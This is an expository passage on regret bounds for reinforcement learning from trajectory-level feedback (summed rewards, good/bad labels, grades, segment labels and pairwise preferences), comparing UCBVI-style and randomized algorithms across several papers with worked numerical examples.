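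With trajectories, a policy's average visit counts may differ from the counts in any single episode. Suppose a policy leads to the left room half the time and to the right room half the time. Its average visit counts put one half on each room, but each episode gives data about only one of them. The "expected" version of the lemma handles this in two steps. First, because u is convex, the uncertainty at the average counts is at most the average uncertainty of the trajectories the policy may produce. Second, over many episodes, the uncertainties of the trajectories that occur add up to nearly their expected sum, with a difference that grows no faster than √K.

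Using actual visit counts also helps when the transitions are unknown. The learner can't compute n_π exactly, but it observes nₖ directly, so errors in its transition estimates don't distort the reward estimate.

With λ = H, the lemma bounds the summed uncertainties by order √(SAHK), and β is of order √(SAH). Multiplying the two gives the first bound in this table, which assumes SA ≥ H.

| Transitions | How the learner explores rewards | Planning | Regret |
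|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Optimism | Hard in general | Õ(SAH √K) |
| Known | Thompson sampling | Ordinary | Õ((SA)^(3/2) H √K) |
| Unknown | Thompson sampling (UCBVI-TS) | Ordinary | Õ(S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K) |

Thompson sampling multiplies the regret bound by √(SA), and not knowing the transitions multiplies it by another √(SH). With per-step rewards, UCBVI achieves a bound of H√(SAK) under the same assumptions. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the UCBVI-TS bound is about 570 times larger, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 320,000 times as many episodes. Efroni and colleagues left open how much of this gap is inherent to the problem and how much comes from their method.

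### Adjusting the policy directly

A learner can also skip estimating the reward. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, raises or lowers the probability of every action in an episode according to the episode's total, so it doesn't need step rewards. But it has no way to look for situations it has not seen, so in the combination lock it learns nothing until it happens to open the lock. Efroni and colleagues conjectured that an exploration bonus would fix this. Others have since proved regret bounds for related methods that use bonuses.

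Such methods are useful partly because the rewards may change from episode to episode, in which case there is no fixed r to estimate by least squares. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) let an adversary choose a different loss (a negative reward) for every step of every episode before learning begins. They measure regret against the best single policy in hindsight, and give the first efficient algorithm whose regret grows like √K in this setting. The bound depends poorly on H, S and A. It is of order H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K, where the factor S⁶ is already a million for ten states.

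Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) improved this in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*. To choose between actions in a state, a learner normally estimates Q, the expected loss from that step on, but it can't measure that loss if it sees only totals. They instead estimate U, the expected loss of the *whole* episode given that the learner takes a particular action in that state at that step. U also includes losses from earlier steps, but under a Markov policy those don't depend on the current action, so they add the same amount to U for every action and don't affect the comparison.

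The three-step example shows the same thing with rewards. If the learner picks at random in the other two steps, its average total is 1.6 with R at step 1 and 1.1 with L. The gap of 0.5 equals the difference between the step 1 rewards, 0.7 for R and 0.2 for L.

The learner can estimate U from only the total and the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. If that probability is 1/10, the learner multiplies the total by ten in episodes where this happens and records zero in the others, which gives the right average. The algorithm actually divides by a slightly larger probability, to keep rare events from producing enormous estimates. After each episode, the learner shifts probability towards actions with low estimated losses, with a bonus for situations that its current policy rarely reaches. If it knows the transitions, its regret is of order H²√(SAK) when SA ≥ H².

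No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses a problem much like the three-step example, in which the learner makes H separate choices among A actions and sees only the sum of the losses. The regret in this problem was already known to be at least of order H²√(AK). Lancewicki and Mansour make S copies of the problem and send the learner to one of them at random in each episode. Each copy gets about K/S episodes, so the total regret is at least of order S × H²√(AK/S) = H²√(SAK).

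All these bounds are for the worst case. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, designed an algorithm whose regret is of order √K when an adversary chooses the losses, but of order log K when the losses come from a fixed distribution and the transitions are known. The algorithm does not need to be told which case applies. The logarithmic bound is inversely proportional to the gaps between the best action and the others, so it is of little use when another action is almost as good as the best one.

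### How much the step rewards were worth

Much of the gap that Efroni and colleagues left open for random rewards with fixed averages came from their method. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tighter confidence region for the rewards and a reference model of the transitions to guide exploration. Its algorithm has regret Õ(√(SAH³K)) for large K, which matches the lower bound in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for learners that see the reward at every step. Seeing only the totals therefore adds at most logarithmic factors to the worst-case regret when K is large.

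The table compares the two kinds of feedback when transitions may differ by step and each step's reward or loss lies between 0 and 1. It leaves out logarithms and smaller terms.

| Setting | Per-step feedback | Total only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average rewards, unknown transitions | H^(3/2) √(SAK), optimal | H^(3/2) √(SAK), optimal for large K |
| Adversarial losses, known transitions | H √(SAK), optimal | H² √(SAK), optimal |
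| Adversarial losses, unknown transitions | H² S √(AK), best known | H³ S √(AK), best known |

An adversary probably makes such a difference because it can make the total vary more. In a rough calculation, learning the rewards step by step, with known transitions, gives regret of about H√(SAK). If the rewards vary independently, their sum varies about √H times as much as one of them, which raises the regret to H^(3/2)√(SAK). Learning unknown transitions already adds that much regret, so the extra noise does not change the order of the bound. But an adversary can make the losses of all H steps rise and fall together. The sum then varies H times as much as a single loss, and the regret rises to H²√(SAK). With 20-step episodes, multiplying the regret by H means that it takes 400 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret.

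Human scores for whole trajectories may well have errors of this second kind. A rater in a bad mood marks down the whole drive rather than one turn, so the error does not average out over the steps.

Seeing only the total reward also adds little regret in linear models when rewards have fixed averages. For known transitions, Liu and colleagues proved matching upper and lower regret bounds of order d√(HK), up to logarithmic factors, whether the learner receives one total per episode or a reward at every step.

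All these results depend on the learner seeing its own trajectory. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) studied a learner that sees the total reward but not the states it visited. They proved that in some problems any such learner has regret of at least order A^(H/2)√K, even with two states per step and total rewards scaled to at most 1. With A = 2 actions and H = 30 steps, A^(H/2) is 32,768. Problems with more structure can be far easier. In their experiments on choosing a few items from a sequence of random offers, their algorithm did about as well as UCBVI with full feedback.

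## UCBVI when the label is only good or bad

A total reward gives the learner an equation for the step rewards, but a good/bad label gives it only one bit. A curve maps the trajectory's hidden score to the probability that the label is good. Efroni and colleagues left this case as an open problem, and Chatterji and colleagues solved it for the logistic curve with two new versions of UCBVI. The first has regret of order √K but may be too slow to run. The second runs in polynomial time but needs extra assumptions and has regret of order K^(2/3).

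The value of a policy is now the probability that its trajectory is labeled "good". The regret is the expected number of additional "good" labels that an optimal policy would have received over the same episodes.

### Scores built from features

The learner knows the feature map φ, which describes each trajectory τ by a vector of d numbers, but not the weight vector w. A trajectory's score is w·φ(τ). Its label is 1 ("good") with probability μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ is the logistic function, and 0 ("bad") otherwise. The Euclidean norm of φ(τ) is at most 1 and that of w is at most B, which the learner knows, so every score lies between −B and B.

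One possible map has an entry for every combination of step, state and action, so d = SAH. Each entry is positive if the trajectory contains that combination and zero if it doesn't. Someone who knows the task can also choose a shorter list of features. Features may describe the order of events, so the task with the key and the treasure fits this model if one feature is "reached the treasure after the key". Somebody has to supply such a feature to the learner.

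In the three-step example, the full map has six entries, and each trajectory has the value 1/√3 in three of them. If the hidden scores are the totals used earlier, the best trajectory, RLR, earns "good" 87% of the time, the second-best, RLL, 84.6%, and the worst, LRL, 69%. The learner would have to play RLR and RLL about 1,600 times each before the expected difference between their rates of "good" labels was twice its standard error. With noiseless totals, one episode of each was enough to tell them apart.

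### Fitting the weights

With totals, the learner could fit the rewards by least squares. Here it chooses the ŵ that minimises

−Σ [ y log μ(w·φ(τ)) + (1 − y) log(1 − μ(w·φ(τ))) ] + ½‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over past episodes and y is the label. The first part is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the labels that came up. No formula gives the minimum directly, but the function is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum that standard methods find quickly.

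The penalty ½‖w‖² matters when all the labels agree. Suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, and the first ten labels are all "good". The best-fitting score would be infinite without the penalty, but the penalty brings the estimate down to 1.6, or an 84% chance of "good". After a thousand "good" labels, the estimate is 5.2, although the true score could easily be 7 or 10.

### Labels that are almost certain

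The slope of the logistic function determines how precisely we can estimate the score from labels. At score x the slope is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), and after n labels the standard error of the estimated score is roughly 1/√(n × slope).

| Score | Chance of "good" | 1 / slope | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

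The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/slope over the allowed scores, so κ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B) if scores can reach B. (Chatterji and colleagues give the bound κ ≤ e^B, which is slightly too small, since κ is never below 4.)

To see how κ enters the algorithm, define the design matrix

M = κI + Σ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ,

where the sum again runs over past episodes. The uncertainty about a trajectory has the same form as with totals, u(τ) = √(φ(τ)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(τ)). The curvature of the loss measures how firmly the labels pin down w. It equals I + Σ μ′ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ, where μ′ is the slope at each trajectory's score. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so the curvature is at least M/κ, and the error in a score can be √κ times as large as u(τ) alone would suggest.

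Using a result on logistic bandits, Chatterji and colleagues show that with high probability, for every trajectory and every episode,

|μ(w·φ(τ)) − μ(ŵ·φ(τ))| ≤ √κ · β · u(τ).

In episode k, β is (1 + B + ρ(√(1 + B) + ρ))^(3/2), where ρ = d log(4 + 4k/d) + 2 log(K/δ) + ½. β therefore grows roughly like d³, while the corresponding factor for totals grows like the square root of the number of unknown rewards.

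The factor √κ may be too pessimistic for this goal. A learner that can't tell a score of 9 from a score of 10 loses almost nothing, because trajectories with either score are labeled "good" more than 99.98% of the time. The bound uses the flattest part of the curve to limit what can be learned about scores from labels, and a much steeper part to convert errors in scores into errors in probabilities, even though a single trajectory can't be on both parts at once.

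### The algorithm

The learner also needs a bonus for uncertain transitions. For a pair that it has visited N(s, a) times, this is

ξ(s, a) = min{ 2, 4√(Λ / N(s, a)) },

where Λ = log(6 (SAH)^H (8KH²)^S log N(s, a) / δ), and ξ is 2 for a pair it has never tried. The optimistic score of a trajectory combines the two bonuses:

min{ 1, μ(ŵ·φ(τ)) + √κ · β · u(τ) } + ξ(s₁, a₁) + … + ξ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}).

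The label part is capped at 1 because the probability that a trajectory is labeled "good" cannot exceed 1. The last action has no transition bonus because nothing follows it.

In each episode of the first version (Algorithm 1 in the paper), the learner

1. fits ŵ to all past labels;
2. estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts, assuming that an untried pair leads to every state with equal probability;
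3. finds the policy with the highest average optimistic score in the estimated model, searching over all policies, including those that use the whole history;
4. plays that policy and adds the new trajectory and its label to the data.

In the first episode it has no data, so it picks actions at random.

Its constants are even less practical than those of UCBVI. In the three-step example with B = 2.25, 10,000 planned episodes and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, a trajectory played in every episode would still have a label bonus of about 35,000 at the end, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The cap would apply to every trajectory throughout the run, so the labels would have no effect on what the learner did. Anyone using the algorithm would have to choose a much smaller bonus.

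### The regret bound

With high probability, the regret is at most

Õ( [ H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) (d³ + B^(3/2)) ] √K + (H + S)HSA ).

| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| H√((H + S)SA) · √K | Uncertain transitions |
| H² · √K | Chance differences between the bonuses on the trajectories played and their averages |
| √(κd) (d³ + B^(3/2)) · √K | Uncertain labels |
| (H + S)HSA | Early visits, when the transition bonuses are still at their cap |

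The third term is the sum of the label bonuses, each of which is √κ times β times the uncertainty u(τ). The uncertainties add up to at most about √(dK), by the same kind of lemma as in the least-squares case.

The first two terms come from replacing the true transitions with estimated ones, which Chatterji and colleagues do one step at a time. For each step h, they compare two kinds of trajectories. One kind follows the estimated model up to step h and the real environment afterwards, and the other switches one step later. The two kinds differ in a single transition, and adding up the differences for all steps gives the full error.

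In ordinary UCBVI, the value after a transition depends only on the new state and the step number. Here it also depends on the earlier states and actions, because they affect the final label. The error bound must therefore hold for up to (SA)^(H−1) histories at once. A union bound divides the allowed chance of failure among them, and the logarithm of their number adds a term proportional to H inside the square root.

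That covers a fixed policy, such as the best one. The learner's own policy depends on the same data as the transition estimates, so the proof must also cover every value function it might have computed. Chatterji and colleagues place these functions on a fine grid. The number of grid functions grows exponentially with S, so its logarithm adds a term proportional to S. (Azar and colleagues avoided this cost in ordinary UCBVI.)

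For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, Λ is about 375. Without the terms for histories and value functions, it would be about 23, so these terms make the transition bonus about four times as large. The first term has a factor of H because the optimistic score includes up to about 2H of transition bonuses, so an error in a transition probability can change the score's average by that much.

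The first term seems to need another factor of √H, because Chatterji and colleagues count K visits in K episodes when they add up the bonuses, although each episode contributes H − 1 visits. On the scale used here, where a whole episode is worth at most 1, the best bound for UCBVI with per-step rewards is of order √(SAK). With 10 states and 20 steps, the first term is about 110 times that bound as published and about 490 times with the extra √H.

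### Why planning is hard

Step 3 of the algorithm may be intractable. Ordinary backward planning computes one value for each state and step, but here the value of an action can depend on the whole history. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the learner can face about 10³¹ different histories before its last action.

It helps if the features add up over the steps, so that φ(τ) = Σₕ φₕ(sₕ, aₕ). The score is then a sum too. The best policy may still depend on the past, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, but the learner needs to remember only its score so far. The learner must remember more to account for the label bonus, because u(τ) depends on the running totals of all d features. A table of every combination of those totals grows exponentially with d.

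### A version that runs in polynomial time

The second version replaces the trajectory's uncertainty with the sum of the uncertainties of its steps, √(φₕᵀ M⁻¹ φₕ). By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than u(τ), so the scores stay optimistic. But it can be far too large. After 100 plays each of LLL and RRL, LLL had an uncertainty of 0.10 in the earlier calculation, but the uncertainties of its three steps add up to 1.33. RLL, which the learner has never played, has an uncertainty of 0.58 and the same sum. The new bonus therefore doesn't distinguish a familiar trajectory from an untried combination of familiar actions.

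Chatterji and colleagues limit the damage by making the learner explore all directions in feature space. Besides assuming that features add up over steps, this requires two more assumptions. First, features from different steps must be orthogonal, which the full map satisfies because each step has its own entries. Second, for every unit vector v, some policy must make the average of v·φ(τ) at least ω, a fixed positive number.

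The full map fails the second condition. If v adds the same amount to all the step 2 entries and subtracts it from all the step 3 entries, v·φ(τ) is zero for every trajectory, so this shift changes neither the label probabilities nor the totals. In the three-step example, a map that works has one number per step, +1/√3 for R and −1/√3 for L, which gives ω ≈ 0.58. But this map forces opposite trajectories to have opposite scores, so if RLR is "good" 87% of the time, LRL must be "good" 13% of the time. The efficient algorithm therefore covers a narrower set of problems than the first version.

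Before it uses any labels, the learner builds an exploration policy (Algorithm 2):

1. It finds the direction v that its data cover least.
2. It treats v·φₕ(s, a) as an ordinary reward for each step and runs EULER, a relative of UCBVI, to find policies that earn a lot of it.
3. It plays those policies to measure their average features, and adds the result to its record of covered directions.
4. It repeats this until every direction has enough coverage, then mixes all the policies it has found in equal shares.

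The learner is given the feature map, so it can calculate these rewards itself. Each round multiplies the determinant of the coverage matrix by at least 1.5, so the number of rounds is at most of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

The main algorithm (Algorithm 3) then begins. In episode k, the learner plays the exploration policy with probability 1/k^(1/3), and otherwise plays the policy with the best optimistic score. Over a million episodes, the learner explores about 15,000 times.

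The exponent 1/3 balances the regret from exploring against the regret from a larger bonus. If the learner explored with probability 1/k^a in episode k, exploration would take up about K^(1−a) episodes, and the least-covered direction would have about that much data. The best-covered direction could have data from all K episodes, or about K^a times as much. The step-by-step bonus can exceed u(τ) by the square root of that ratio, up to other factors, which raises the regret from K^(1/2) to K^(1/2 + a/2). The two sources of regret are equal when 1 − a = 1/2 + a/2, so a = 1/3 and both grow like K^(2/3).

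The leading term of the regret bound is (√(κH) · d/ω)(d³ + B^(3/2)) K^(2/3). Average regret now shrinks like 1/K^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

The learner can plan efficiently because it now needs only three running totals from the history: the score, the label bonus and the transition bonus. It rounds each total to a grid and plans backwards over combinations of state and rounded totals. With a fine enough grid, the resulting policy is within ε of the best. If the totals can be as large as ζ, the grid has 12H²ζ/ε cells for each total.

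The algorithm runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. For a three-step problem with ζ = 4 and ε = 0.1, each of the three totals needs 4,320 cells, so the table has about 80 billion entries for every state and step. The learner could leave out the third total and add the transition bonuses like ordinary step rewards, because they lie outside the cap. The table would then have about 19 million entries per state and step.

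### What the experiments tested

The experiments in the appendix of Chatterji and colleagues' paper train a neural network with REINFORCE, rather than using any of these algorithms. The agent and its goal start at random points on a 10 × 15 grid, and the agent has 30 steps to reach the goal. A trajectory gets the label 1 if the agent spends the last three steps at the goal or right next to it, and 0 otherwise. The network receives the coordinates of the agent and the goal, and each update uses 30 trajectories. Over 40 runs, Chatterji and colleagues found that the agent could learn a good policy from these labels alone.

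The task is fairly easy to explore because the start and the goal are sometimes close together, which gives even an untrained agent some chance of a "good" label. The labels also follow a fixed rule, whereas the logistic model draws them at random. The experiment shows that simple policy updates can work with one bit per episode, but it provides no evidence about the bonuses or the exploration policy.

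### Grades instead of good or bad

A rater could also give a grade, such as 0 to 5. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the logistic model to G grades. Each grade i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and a trajectory receives that grade with probability

exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / [ exp(w₀·φ(τ)) + … + exp(w_{G−1}·φ(τ)) ].

The learner tries to maximise the average grade. With two grades, the model reduces to the logistic model with w = w₁ − w₀. Six grades can carry up to 2.6 bits per episode, compared with one bit for two grades.

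Their algorithm, K-UCBVI (K is the number of grades), assumes that the transition probabilities are known. It fits the weights wᵢ to past grades, adds a bonus to each trajectory's predicted grade and looks for the best policy. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but also contains a factor of e^(8B), where B/G is the maximum length of each wᵢ. For B = 1 this factor is about 3,000.

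The theory has two weaknesses. First, the bonus is the same for every trajectory. Adding the same number to all of them doesn't change which policy looks best, except where the cap on the grade applies, so the bonus barely directs exploration. The proof instead assumes that the data always cover every direction of the weights. Second, this assumption can't be true as stated, because adding the same list to all the wᵢ leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data can measure that direction. Fixing one grade's weights at zero would remove this redundancy, but the learner would still need a way to explore the other directions.

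In the experiments, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid had 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger square. Its moves went in the intended direction 91% of the time. Elahi and colleagues used four and six grades, which rose with the number of coins collected. They replaced the theoretical bonus with 10/√n after n episodes, and used REINFORCE to search for policies that depend only on the current state. Over 20 runs of 6,000 episodes, the agent learned the task. It learned more slowly when they replaced some grades with random ones.

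These results support the practical method more than the theory behind it. They also don't settle how much grades help, because the reported comparisons vary the noise and the bonus size but include no learner with good/bad labels.

### Labels on segments

Another way to get more information is to split each H-step trajectory into m equal segments and label each one, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. If step rewards lie between −r and r, a segment's score lies between −Hr/m and Hr/m, so shorter segments keep scores closer to zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

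The labels follow the logistic model, but the learner tries to maximise the total hidden reward, whereas Chatterji and colleagues maximise the number of "good" labels. Ordinary backward planning therefore works. The learner fits the step rewards to the labels, adds correlated random noise to those rewards as in UCBVI-TS, and plans with the result. The method is efficient whether or not the transitions are known, and its regret still grows like √K.

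The regret bound contains the factor e^(Hr/(2m)). A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid nearly this much exponential growth when K is large. Leaving out an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, the lower bound depends on m through √m · e^(Hr/(2m)). For H = 100 and r = 0.5, this gives:

| Segments | Steps per segment | √m · e^(Hr/(2m)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 2 | 50 | 380,000 |
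| 5 | 20 | 330 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 50 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 13 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first few cuts. With about 20 segments, the scores are already on a fairly steep part of the curve. More cuts produce more labels, but each label depends on a smaller part of the difference between a good and a bad trajectory.

The experiments used the same H and r, with 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes. Regret, averaged over 20 runs, fell rapidly as the number of segments rose and was far larger with one segment than with 20.

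The exponential lower bound depends on whether the goal is to maximize the score or the number of "good" labels. It comes from a problem in which the right action leads to slightly higher rewards for the rest of the episode, but nearly every trajectory is labeled "good" anyway. Suppose a whole trajectory with a score of about x receives one label. Detecting a small gap g between two scores then takes about eˣ/g² labels. If the goal is the highest score, each wrong choice loses g, and the regret ends up proportional to e^(x/2). If the goal is only to get "good" labels, each wrong choice loses about g · e⁻ˣ, because the probability of "good" barely changes with the score, and the regret is proportional to e^(−x/2). For x = 5, these factors are about 12 and 0.08. Nearly certain labels are therefore a serious problem only if differences between "good" trajectories matter, and this example doesn't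 show that the √κ in Chatterji and colleagues' bound is necessary.

When labels give each segment's total reward and the transitions are known, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* gives an algorithm with regret of order SA√(HK) for any number of segments m, ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. This improves on the earlier bound of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H. The algorithm first runs exploratory episodes, chosen so that no policy's value is too uncertain when the optimistic phase starts. The lower bound is of order √(SAHK), which also doesn't depend on m. In experiments with 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

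A rater who gives totals can therefore score the whole trajectory at once without slowing the learner much, but one who answers only "good" or "bad" should divide long trajectories into segments short enough that both answers are reasonably likely.

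## Learning from which of two trajectories is preferred

Comparing two trajectories is another way to keep both labels likely, because the label depends only on the difference between their scores. But the learner also has to choose which trajectories to compare.

Pacchiano and colleagues study a learner that runs two policies in every round, sees both trajectories and receives one bit naming the winner. As with good/bad labels, a trajectory's hidden score is w·φ(τ), so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

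P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( w·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) ).

This is also the chance of a "good" label for a single trajectory with features φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), so the learner can estimate w by the same logistic regression. The rest of Chatterji and colleagues' method does not carry over directly, because it chooses one policy at a time.

### Regret when two policies run

Both policies count towards the regret. Write s(π) for the average score of policy π, π* for the best policy, and πₖ and πₖ′ for the two policies of round k. Then

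Regret(K) = Σ [ 2s(π*) − s(πₖ) − s(πₖ′) ] / 2,

where the sum runs over all K rounds. To stop losing, the learner must eventually run two policies that are both close to the best, even though comparing them teaches it little.

Regret can also be measured in probabilities, as

Σ [ P(π* preferred to πₖ) + P(π* preferred to πₖ′) − 1 ] / 2,

which is zero when both policies are as good as π*. If the features and weights have length at most 1, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this regret is between 13% and 50% of the regret in scores. An algorithm with a good bound on one therefore has a good bound on the other.

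The probability in this formula, σ(s(π) − s(π′)), is computed from the policies' average scores, so it can differ from the share of comparisons between trajectories that π would win. Suppose π′ always scores 0, while π scores 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. Then π averages 1.2, and the formula gives it a 77% chance of being preferred, but it would win only about 42% of comparisons between trajectories.

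### Choosing the pair

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy. It records past rounds in a matrix M, which starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by (φ(πₖ) − φ(πₖ′))(φ(πₖ) − φ(πₖ′))ᵀ after each round. The uncertainty about the difference between two policies is

u(π, π′) = √( (φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′)) ).

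In each round, the learner

1. fits ŵ to the past comparisons;
2. keeps every policy π for which ŵ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + γ·u(π, π′) ≥ 0 against every other policy π′;
3. plays the two remaining policies with the largest u(π, π′);
4. adds the result to its data.

The factor γ is large enough that, with high probability, no estimated difference is wrong by more than γ·u. Step 2 therefore removes a policy only if some other policy is clearly better, and π* always stays.

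Step 3 links the loss in each round to the uncertainty of the pair the learner plays. If π has survived, its estimated score is at most γ·u(π*, π) below that of π*, so its true score is at most 2γ·u(π*, π) below. Both policies are in the remaining set, and the learner plays the pair in that set with the largest uncertainty, so the loss is at most 2γ times that pair's uncertainty. The comparison then reduces this uncertainty, and a lemma like the one for totals shows that its sum over K rounds grows only like √K.

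### Comparisons in the three-step example

In the three-step example, a learner given totals could find the total for LLL and the effect of switching from L to R at each step. Comparisons reveal only the three effects, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.2. These are enough to choose RLR, although the learner cannot tell whether RLR is worth 1.9 or −98.1.

Each trajectory has three features, one per step, equal to 1 for R and 0 for L. At the start the learner keeps all eight policies, and the most uncertain pairs are trajectories that differ at every step.

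| Pair | Difference in score | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| RRR and LLL | 0.3 | 57% |
| RRL and LLR | −0.1 | 48% |
| RLR and LRL | 1.1 | 75% |
| RLL and LRR | 0.7 | 67% |

Any three of these differences determine all three effects. For example, moving from the second row to the first changes the difference by 0.4, which is twice the effect of R at step 3.

Opposite pairs are also efficient, because each comparison gives information about all three steps. If the learner divides its rounds equally among the four pairs, it needs about 450 comparisons before the effect of R at step 3 is twice its standard error. It would need about 1,200 if it compared trajectories that differ at only one step, such as RLL and LLL. Once the learner is sure that R is better at step 1, it drops every policy that starts with L, and the remaining pairs differ only at steps 2 and 3.

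### Why a bonus for each policy is not enough

UCBVI gives each policy an optimistic value and plays the policy with the highest. When the learner only sees comparisons, the uncertainty about a single policy's score is the wrong quantity to use. In the three-step example, the full feature map has an entry for each action at each step. Every trajectory uses exactly one action per step, so adding the same amount to the scores of both actions at a step doesn't affect any comparison. If M starts as the identity matrix, the uncertainty about any single trajectory's score therefore stays above 0.7 however many comparisons the learner makes, while the uncertainty about differences shrinks towards zero.

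A bonus for one policy also doesn't determine which policy the learner should compare it with. If the learner ran the policy it ranks highest twice here, it would get two identical trajectories, and the label would be equally likely to favour either one.

A single-policy bonus can work if the policy on the other side of the comparison stays fixed. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, so the uncertainty about a comparison depends only on the new policy. But a reference can become too easy to beat, and then further improvement barely changes the labels.

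### What the guarantee costs

For known transitions, the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is of order κd√K, where κ is the curvature constant from the good/bad case. It does not depend on the number of states or actions. For unknown transitions, the learner also estimates the transitions from visit counts and prefers pairs whose transitions are uncertain. The bound is then

Õ( κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2) S√(AdK) ).

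These bounds come from the paper's theorems; its abstract gives different ones. Both theorems treat the limits on the lengths of the features and weights as constants. The hidden constants are so large that, with three features, lengths of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for known transitions exceeds the most any learner could lose until K reaches roughly ten million.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently. In this example, where the state is only the step number, three steps and two actions give 8 policies and 28 pairs, but thirty steps give about 6 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that the set of surviving policies can be exponentially large. Finding the most uncertain pair is also hard because, even with one policy fixed, the learner has to maximise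 a convex function over policies, the same obstacle that stopped optimistic planning with totals.

Two earlier approaches were easier to run but had weaker guarantees. In dueling posterior sampling (2020), Novoseller and colleagues chose policies by sampling possible models of the problem from a probability distribution. They showed that average regret eventually goes to zero, but gave no bound for a finite number of rounds. Xu and colleagues (2020) bounded the number of rounds needed to find a policy within ε of the best. Their efficient method first explores without rewards, then uses an algorithm for dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares two options from a fixed list.

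Xu and colleagues require preferences to be consistent in two ways, but not to follow a logistic curve. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. A's advantage over C must also be no larger than A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. The method works only when states and actions can be listed in a table, and its guarantee covers the final policy rather than the regret during learning.

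### Random rewards instead of a search over pairs

Wu and Sun avoid the search by using random noise, as UCBVI-TS did for totals. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes a linear Markov decision process and, in each round,

1. fits the reward weights to past comparisons;
2. adds correlated noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that past differences between trajectories have measured poorly;
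3. plans backwards with these noisy rewards, also adding noise to the estimated future values;
4. runs the resulting policy and the policy from the previous round, and compares the two trajectories.

Ordinary planning still works because every step keeps its own reward. Where the learner has too little data about a state–action pair, it replaces the noisy future value with the largest possible value. Capping all the values instead would bias the noise, much as it did for totals.

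Using the previous policy as the opponent removes the need to search for a second one. The total loss is also easy to analyse, because every policy appears once as the new policy and once as the opponent, which makes the total about twice the loss of the new policies alone. The opponent also does not depend on the current round's noise, and the proof relies on this independence to show that the new policy is optimistic often enough.

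Wu and Sun conclude from this that the two trajectories should come from a mix of new and older policies. Christiano and colleagues took both from the same policy, but a policy's trajectories become more alike as it becomes more predictable, which makes comparing them less useful.

PR-LSVI was the first algorithm for this kind of feedback to combine a proven √K regret bound with polynomial running time, even for small tables. The bound is still far from practical, partly because it includes a term of order d^(17/2) H^(11/2) that does not grow with K. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, where d = 40, this term is about 6 × 10²⁰ before any other factors. κ can also be enormous, because it grows like e^H when step rewards are between 0 and 1, since the total rewards of two trajectories can then differ by as much as H.

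*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the same idea without assuming linear transitions. The learner draws noisy reward weights and passes them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds a nearly optimal policy for the reward they define. A trajectory from this policy is then compared with one from the previous policy.

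| Method | Transitions | Leading term of regret | Can it run efficiently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Known | κd√K | No known way |
| Wu and Sun | Unknown, linear | √(κ + B²) · d³H^(5/2)√K | Yes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Any that the ordinary algorithm can handle | √κ · d^(3/2)√K | As efficiently as the ordinary algorithm |

B limits the length of the reward weights. The three bounds use different scales because Wu and Sun add the losses of both policies instead of averaging them, and the other two rows leave out limits on the size of the scores. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound also covers only the policies the learner compares. It leaves out any practice the ordinary algorithm needs to learn each new policy, which is where the difficulty of exploring an unknown environment now lies.

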